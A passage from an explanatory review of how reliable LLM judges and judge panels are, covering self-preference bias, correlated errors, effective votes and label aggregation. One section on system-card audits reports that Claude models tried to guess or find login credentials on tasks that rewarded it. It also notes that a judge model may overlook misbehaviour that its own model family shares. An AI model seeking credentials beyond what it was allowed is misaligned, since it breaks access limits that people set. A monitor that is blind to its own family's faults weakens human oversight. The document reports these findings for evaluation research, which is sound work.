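where α is between 0 and 1. The total size of the judges' biases can't increase, but it doesn't have to fall either. Here are two invented cases with α = 0.5, in which three judges misjudge a model's Elo score.

| | Biases before | Biases after | Total size before | Total size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases in different directions | −30, 0, +60 | −10, +5, +35 | 90 | 50 |
| Biases in the same direction | +10, +20, +60 | +20, +25, +45 | 90 | 90 |

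In the second case, the judges agree more but are no more accurate overall, and the best judge gets worse. The average bias stays the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it.

The third row of their results shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. Without information about the judge's own answer, the network brought the judges' scores closer together than the full version did, but the scores matched human judgement less well than before the correction. Someone who looked only at agreement would have chosen this version, and would have needed human labels to see that it was worse.

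### Grading a developer's new model

AI developers also use their own models to check whether new models behave safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions for each model compared. In each session, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a separate judge model scores the result on several dozen qualities, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. In other tests, Anthropic used its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating during training.

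Based on the audit, the card concludes that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and it reported an automated alignment result in its launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

To check for self-preference, Anthropic had Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced the transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger one for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

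Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *The Quiet Bundling* describes one in which researchers randomly attributed 25 pieces of code to Claude, to OpenAI's Codex, to a person or to nobody. Neither company's coding agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labeled as its own company's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming the author can bias a judge in either direction.

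Changing only the label isolates a judge's bias towards a name, because the transcript stays the same. For the same reason, it can't detect the other problems in this section. A judge that scores Claude's style higher will do so under both labels, and one that fails to detect a harmful action will miss it both times, so the measured bias will be zero.

Anthropic says the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Leniency towards the name Claude should largely cancel out when all the models are versions of Claude. But the comparison assumes that the judge notices bad behaviour as reliably in the new model as in the older ones. If the judge is a Claude model, that assumption could fail when the new model's mistakes are more like the judge's own, or harder to spot.

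A judge could find it especially hard to recognise bad habits that its whole model family shares. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began with a login screen but no password, every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every run. By having people read transcripts during Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic had discovered that some tasks rewarded such behaviour.

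## Nine judges voting together

A developer who doesn't trust one LLM judge can ask several and take the majority verdict. If the judges' errors are independent, the majority is right much more often than any one of them. But language models share many errors. In one test, a panel of nine models from seven families was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. One of the nine did about as well alone. Some of the answers counted as shared errors were defensible because the questions were ambiguous, but judges also share many errors on questions with clear answers.

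### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups that settle yes/no questions by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form, which has two conditions:

- *Competence.* Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than a half.
- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right tells you nothing about whether the others are.

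If both hold, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For example, three voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If independent judges each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time, and one of 25 is right 98% of the time. Panels are attractive because a developer can apparently turn several mediocre judges into one excellent judge. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

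Voters who never communicate can still fail the independence condition. According to the encyclopedia, shared evidence, concepts and methods make people's votes correlate even in a secret ballot. LLM judges on an ordinary panel don't see one another's votes either, but they read the same prompt and have learned from much of the same text.

Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary and 20% are misleading. Each judge is right on 80% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the misleading ones, and the judges err independently within each kind.

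| | One judge | Nine judges | A very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Misleading questions | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| All questions | 70% | 80% | 80% |

As in the first example, a single judge is right 70% of the time, but nine judges now reach only 80% instead of 90%, and a panel of any size stays below 81%. Across all the questions, the judges are competent but their errors are correlated, while within the misleading questions their errors are independent but the judges are not competent. Either way, one of Condorcet's conditions fails, and the encyclopedia argues that real decisions almost always have this problem.

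### Kohli's panel

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of the theorem. The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

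These tasks involve labelling sentences, not grading another system's work. Kohli therefore also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

For comparison, Kohli simulated a panel with independent errors:

1. Measure how often each judge gives each label when a given label is correct, separately for questions with low, medium and high human disagreement.
2. For each question, draw every judge's vote at random according to those rates, with no link between the judges.
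3. Take the majority, and repeat 10,000 times.

| Questions | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The 94% for MNLI matches a simple calculation from the judges' average accuracy of 67.5%. If wrong votes fall equally on the two wrong labels, the vote of nine independent judges with that accuracy is right about 94% of the time. Because the wrong votes can split, the correct label sometimes wins with only four votes out of nine.

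### The effective number of votes

The last column of the table uses a formula from survey research. Interviewing nine people from one household gives less information about a city than interviewing nine strangers, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

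Record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. Let v be the variance of one judge's record and φ the average correlation between two judges' records. The average of k such records has variance

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

while the average of n independent records has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges give

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes

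If two judges are each wrong on 32.5% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 11% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.391, both will be wrong on about 19%.

As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here. Five judges already give 1.95 effective votes, and 100 would give only 2.52 if the new judges' errors were as correlated as those of the first nine.

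Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the judges were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were right on 90.9% of these, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. They gave the same wrong label on the other 29. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the questions where at least one judge disagreed.

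Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Better ways to combine the votes

Kohli tried to close the gap between the real and simulated panels by combining the votes differently. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another method gives more weight to judges that did better on labelled questions. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method uses the correlations between judges to set their weights. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

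Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges' correlated errors, not how their votes are combined. The table above doesn't fully support this. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a way of combining votes, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires labelled questions, but the accuracy-weighted method used those too. Its weights probably differed too little to matter. On MNLI, for example, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy would be almost equal.

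### When the correct answer is itself a majority vote

An "error" in the three sentence datasets means choosing a different label from most of the 100 people. Many of the questions are ambiguous, partly by design. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, and they chose SNLI and MNLI questions on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed.

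In one example, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second describes the person falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people said that the first sentence entails the second, and fifty said that it neither entails nor contradicts it. If all nine judges choose the same one of these labels, they are scored as either all right or all wrong, and if they are scored as wrong, they appear to share an error.

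This accounts for some of Kohli's result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions, and 36 of these were in the third of questions with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Small groups of people would also have made many such errors. Nie and colleagues found that the majority of the original five labellers disagreed with the majority of 100 on 32% of the MNLI questions, which is about the average model's error rate. The selection of questions makes the five labellers look worse than usual, but it also made the task harder for the models.

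Other evidence shows that ambiguity isn't the main cause. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench it had even fewer than on MNLI. The judges also shared some tendencies. They wrongly chose "contradiction" in about half of the 51 cases, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all questions. On RewardBench, all nine tended to favour whichever answer came first.

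*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested judges on predicting the results of real A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users and measures which does better. The correct answers therefore didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the results.

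Kohli also estimated the effective votes of a human panel by drawing ten of the 100 labels for each question. The panel had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the figures for the models. The comparison favours people, because the same 100 labels determine the correct answer. But it also suggests that nine effective votes was never a realistic target. The ten labels for a question are drawn at random, so their errors correlate only because some questions divide people more than others, and this is enough to reduce ten votes to between four and six.

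Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure how closely the spread of a panel's votes matches the spread of human opinion, so they don't have to choose one correct label. They then calculate how many randomly chosen people would match human opinion equally well. For the parachute question, where human opinion is split 50/50, the expected squared error for m people is 0.5/m. A panel that splits 80/20 has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so it is worth 0.5/0.18 ≈ 2.8 people. A unanimous panel has a squared error of 0.5 and is worth one person.

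On 1,000 questions from each of the same three datasets, a panel of 32 models was worth fewer than four people: 2.3 on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Counting errors against a single correct label, as Kohli did, gave the panel 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, so allowing for disagreement makes it look better.

### Models from different companies

In Kohli's panel, choosing judges from different companies barely made their errors more independent. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

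Kim and colleagues, whose study of 71 models appeared earlier, found the same in a larger set of 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an underlying architecture added about 8, so neither explains most of the excess over chance. Among the 71 models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

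Shared errors also distort rankings. Kim and colleagues used one strong model's answers as the answer key for the others. Like the judges in the previous section, the strong model accepted errors it had made itself, so it overrated less accurate models. It also underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. A majority vote used as an answer key would do the same wherever the majority is wrong.

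### What a panel is better than

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Kohli reconciles the two results by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Kohli's own panel was 4.5 points more accurate on MNLI than its average member.

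But the 2024 panel agreed with people more closely than any single judge did on two of three sets of factual questions. On one set, its kappa was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for the best single judge. It also came closest to Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, and it cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

The evidence is limited because the judges of factual questions saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response contained it. GPT-4's poor result also depended on the prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead on those questions.

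Later results are mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed each individual combination. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models identified correct answers to reasoning problems better than agreement between repeated answers from one model. But *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites several recent studies showing that combining models rarely beats using the strongest one alone.

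Someone who doesn't know which judge is best has more reason to use a panel. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a source supported a summary, but one of the weakest at judging whether the summary was complete. On one task, a simple average of all the judges scored 0.58 and the best single judge scored 0.63. A method that chose different judges for each item scored higher than both.

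### Accurate judges with few effective votes

Kohli's panel included several models that were old by 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.64 | 88.2% |
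| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The same six and the five small models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their panel had the fewest effective votes in the table and the most accurate majority. The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make, so it can't show which panel to trust most.

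Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the number of effective votes and raised accuracy slightly. Part of the accuracy gain may come from having an odd number of judges, since Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong. The larger panel was still less accurate than GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.5 alone.

Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges from their 32. The most accurate individual judges never made the best panel. Replacing one or two of them improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. The judges removed ranked among the top six individually, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Choosing these replacements required human labels, and the gains might be smaller on new questions.

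Correlated errors also affect statistical tests. If ten judges each compare two systems' answers to 100 questions, the developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 questions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, treating the votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each question once gave 1.52, which is not significant. In one RewardBench category, the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference that the correct test did not in 28% of samples. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

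### Repeated votes and debates

Asking one judge several times is easier than assembling a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries made up of repeated samples from one model on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors in repeated samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth about 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model are worth 1.3 to 1.4.

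The correlation is high because the model's probabilities differ from question to question, even though it draws each sample for a given question separately from the same probabilities. If a judge picks the right answer 98% of the time on one question and 2% of the time on another, asking each question again mostly gives the same verdicts.

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because its accuracy was below 50%, five independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%. Across all the repeated-sample juries, which are better evidence than a single judge, predictions that assumed independence typically missed a jury's accuracy on LLMBar by 7.8 points, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by 0.8.

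Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. They don't attribute this rise to the debate, because their program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. The final results also suggest that the accuracy of such pairs came mostly from the stronger judge, since Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone.

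*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a different form of debate, in which judges took on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. Every version gave significantly less consistent verdicts than judging without a debate, regardless of the roles, the number of rounds or the way the judges exchanged arguments.

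## Estimating accuracy from several unchecked labellers

The rates at which a panel's labellers agree can be used to estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979, and researchers now apply it to language models. It works if the labellers' errors are conditionally independent given the correct answer. If some labellers share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of the others. In one test with 13 AI agents, it ranked the six weakest highest. Newer methods allow for some kinds of shared error, but each adds its own assumption. A small random sample of human labels removes the need for these assumptions, but a judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

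### Three agreement rates for three accuracies

The two systems' 82% agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies, so even with independent errors the calculation had to assume that the systems were equally accurate. A third labeller makes that assumption unnecessary, because three labellers have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies.

Let the true label Y be +1 or −1, with both equally common, and let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the three labellers' answers. Suppose that each labeller errs equally often on both labels. The product X₁Y is 1 when the first labeller is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

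r₁ = accuracy − error rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect labeller. In the same way, let c₁₂ be the average of X₁X₂, which equals the first two labellers' agreement rate minus their disagreement rate. Since Y² = 1,

X₁X₂ = (X₁Y)(X₂Y)

If the errors are conditionally independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so c₁₂ = r₁r₂. The same holds for the other pairs, and therefore

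c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (r₁r₂)(r₁r₃) / (r₂r₃) = r₁²

r₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

and the first labeller's accuracy is (1 + r₁)/2. Taking the positive root assumes that the labeller does better than chance.

For example, suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, so r₁ = √0.64 = 0.8 and labeller 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for labeller 2 and 70% for labeller 3.

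Dawid and Skene's full method also handles more than two labels, and labellers that confuse some labels more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which recommends it for models with different systematic biases, sets out the usual algorithm. With a majority vote as the starting point, it runs as follows:

1. Guess the true label of every item.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each labeller reports label j when the truth is k.
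3. Recalculate the probability that an item's true label is k. It is proportional to the frequency of k multiplied by each labeller's probability of giving its answer if k is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Multiplying the labellers' probabilities in step 3 is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent.

The method needs at least three labellers, because two never give enough equations to determine their error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless used it with two language models that classified code comments. The algorithm started from error rates measured on 400 human labels. Many sets of error rates would have fitted the two models' answers equally well, so the result must depend heavily on those starting values.

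### When two labellers share errors

Suppose three labellers are each 80% accurate, so r = 0.6 for each. If their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of items, so c = 0.36 for every pair, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 80% for each labeller.

Now suppose that labellers 1 and 2 learned from the same faulty material and agree on 85% of items, so c₁₂ = 0.70. They are still 80% accurate, but on 1,000 items they are now both wrong on 125 instead of 40. The third labeller's errors remain independent of theirs. The formula gives

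r₁ = r₂ = √(0.70 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.84

r₃ = √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.70) = 0.43

or accuracies of about 92% for the pair and 72% for the third labeller.

| Agreement of labellers 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy of 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 85% | 75% |
| 85% | 92% | 72% |
| 95% | 97% | 69% |
| 100% (identical answers) | 100% | 68% |

All three labellers are 80% accurate in every row. The estimates go wrong because the formula assumes independent errors, and two labellers with independent errors would agree this often only if both were highly accurate. The formula therefore overestimates their accuracy. The third labeller agrees with each of the pair on just 68% of items, so the formula underestimates its accuracy.

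The probabilities for individual items are also wrong. When the pair gives one label and the third labeller gives the other, the estimated accuracies imply a 98% chance that the pair is right, but it is right in 145 of every 245 such cases, or 59%.

### Six weak agents and three weak graders

Berti-Equille found this failure in a real panel of 13 agents (*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, 2026). The agents ran on five open models, with different prompts or added retrieval, and answered 160 MMLU questions. Six used Llama 3.2 and were 43% to 49% accurate, while four used Qwen2.5 and were 76% to 83% accurate. A majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, and a simple version of Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates one accuracy for each agent, was right 50.0% of the time.

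The method's answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents, the largest group, on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. The estimated accuracies had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the true ones. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same code was 99.2% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the majority vote, so shared errors caused the failure.

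Even slight dependence can matter if the labellers are weak. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a tutorial for the NTQR software package, had Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4 Turbo check 281 arithmetic solutions, 84.3% of which contained faulty reasoning. Gemini and Mistral caught only 9% and 11% of the faulty ones. The tutorial reports a maximum dependence of about 1.2% between two graders' errors and counts this as success in finding independent graders.

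But the estimates were still off. Assuming independence gave estimates of 77.6% for the share of faulty solutions and 103.6% for Mistral's accuracy on the sound ones. The 1.2% is a covariance, which is large compared with the graders' skill. Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo agreed slightly more often than they would by chance, and according to the published counts, only about a third of this excess came from skill and the rest from dependence.

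NTQR treats the impossible 103.6% as an advantage because it shows the user that something is wrong. It did so in this case, but in the example with three equally good labellers, 92% and 72% are plausible figures, and nothing in the data would raise suspicion.

### Testing for independence

Three labellers leave nothing to test, because three accuracies can usually be found to fit any three agreement rates. A fourth labeller brings the total to six agreement rates for four accuracies. If all the errors are independent, then

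c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

since each product equals r₁r₂r₃r₄. Adding a fourth labeller to the example, also independent and 80% accurate, gives 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.25 for the first product and 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 for the other two, which exposes the pair. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, recommend testing independence with more than three labellers in this way.

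Such a test can't detect an error that all the labellers share. Suppose every question has a popular answer, which is right 86% of the time, and each labeller independently gives the popular answer 92% of the time. For yes/no questions, each labeller is then right 80% of the time. Their answers pass any test of independence, because they are independent once you know the popular answer. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each labeller's accuracy as 92%, which is how often the labeller matches the popular answer.

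Tests that use true labels usually show that labellers' errors are dependent. All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. Two other studies tested different versions of the independence assumption, and their results seem to conflict.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) gave each of 20 prompts to eight classifiers 100 times. A significant dependence between the classifiers' answers appeared on only one prompt, which is as many as chance would produce. This is expected, because separate requests to separate models can't influence each other. Across prompts, however, the answers were correlated because the same prompts were difficult for different classifiers. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that labellers' answers are independent of one another across all items with the same true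 label, so this correlation violates that assumption.

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model. The strongest form of their guarantee requires two answers from language models to be roughly uncorrelated once a third such answer is known. They tested this assumption with five types of model on two sets of subjective questions. Some correlation usually remained, and they concluded that the assumption was too strong.

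Both results make sense if a model's tendencies vary by question, which was also why one judge's repeated votes shared errors. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time to half of the questions and 10% of the time to the rest. Two of its answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.64. Knowing that a third answer was yes reduces the correlation only to 0.39, because the question could still be of either kind. Fixing the question reduces it to zero. The true label, like the third answer, usually gives only partial information about what makes a question easy or hard.

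### Models of shared error

One remedy is therefore to include the difficulty in the model. A method called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, gives each labeller an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label to

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A labeller with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 50% of the time when β = 0. Because β is a single number for each item, it can't show that a question is hard for one family of models and easy for another.

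Egami and Shin assume that three or more labellers err independently given both the true label and measured features of the text, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). Labellers can then share errors on long or ambiguous texts, as long as the features capture what makes those texts difficult. They suggest choosing models from different families to make the independence assumption more plausible, and report good results on real data where it held only approximately.

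*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* offers some support for this approach. Its model also treats answers as independent given the true label and an embedding of the prompt. On six of seven tasks, the correlations it predicted for new prompts were within 4% of the measured values on average. On the smallest task, they were 83% to 85% of the measured values. This shows that text features can account for most shared errors. But the model learned from labelled data, so the result doesn't show that the relationship between text features and shared errors can be learned without labels.

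Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the links between judges directly. Let J₁, J₂ and so on be the judges' votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number hᵢ sets how readily judge i votes yes, and a positive Wᵢⱼ makes judges i and j more likely to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the judges are independent. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to unlabelled votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the resulting labels were correct.

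| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same links for both true labels | Separate links for each true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is the summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The gains of 7 to 8 points over the weighted vote are substantial. The model still assumes that judges interact only in pairs, and that the links are the same for every item with the same true label. It also needs a fairly large panel. With four judges, the version with separate links has 21 unknowns, but the votes give only 15 independent frequencies. With six judges, there are 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies. The main results don't include the best single judge, so they don't show whether combining the votes was better than using that judge alone.

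### Giving each group one vote

Berti-Equille's simpler method reduced the weight of agents that shared a model. Each of the six Llama agents got a sixth of a vote, each of the four Qwen agents got a quarter, and each of the three agents that didn't share a model got a full vote. The method then estimates the agents' accuracies repeatedly, as Dawid and Skene's does, but nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The table shows the results on three sets of questions. On a fourth, almost every method was about 97% accurate.

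| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| One vote per base model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best agent, chosen using labels for half of the questions | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

Only the improvement over majority vote on MMLU was statistically significant. On 10,000 MMLU questions, the improvement was smaller (70.7% compared with 67.4%) but also significant.

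The method relies on the largest group being weaker than the other agents. Berti-Equille tested it on hundreds of smaller panels drawn from the 13 agents. On MMLU, it beat the majority vote in 98% of the random panels whose largest group was not the most accurate, typically by 10 points. It lost in 84% of the panels whose largest group was the most accurate, typically by 3 points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, while the weighted method stayed at 71% to 72% because it counted the copies as one group.

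A developer without labels can't tell which situation applies. Berti-Equille tried to predict whether the weights would help using two statistics that need no labels, including how often the largest group agreed with everyone else. Across all the question sets, their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.51, which is close to guessing.

Berti-Equille also tried reducing the weight only of agents that shared wrong answers, using the method's current estimates to decide which answers were wrong. This failed when the faulty group was in the majority, because the group's answers became the estimated truth and its members then appeared to share no errors.

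### Reporting an interval

A developer can also drop the independence assumption and accept a range instead of a single figure. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) works out such ranges for the share of items with a given true label. If the label is "correct answer", this share is the accuracy of the system the judges are grading.

Without further information, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many judges vote, because their votes could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many yes votes as wrong ones doesn't narrow this range, because the votes could still carry no information. More unlabelled examples can't narrow it either, as in Garg and colleagues' result about classifiers on new data.

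Knowing the minimum values of a judge's sensitivity and specificity narrows the range of possible accuracies for the system. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers, and earlier checks show that it passes at least 90% of correct answers and fails at least 80% of wrong ones.

- Correct answers can make up at most 0.7/0.9 = 78% of the total, or the judge would have passed more than 70%.
- Wrong answers can make up at most 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, or it would have failed more than 30%.

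The system's accuracy is therefore between 62.5% and 78%. The pass-rate formula in the section on single judges gave 71% for the same figures, but it treats them as exact rates rather than minimums. A second judge can narrow the interval. If it passes 60% of all answers, including at least 80% of the correct ones, and fails at least 90% of the wrong ones, the accuracy must be between 56% and 75%. The accuracy must lie in both intervals, so it is between 62.5% and 75%. Combining the intervals this way is valid even if the two judges make all their errors on the same answers.

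Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic.

| Judge | Share flagged as toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6–78.9% |

The interval for GPT-4 lies inside the other two, so the weaker judges did not narrow it. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured error rates widened it to 46.8–74.4%. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of judges that flagged each response, not which ones, the original interval widened to 34.8–73.1%.

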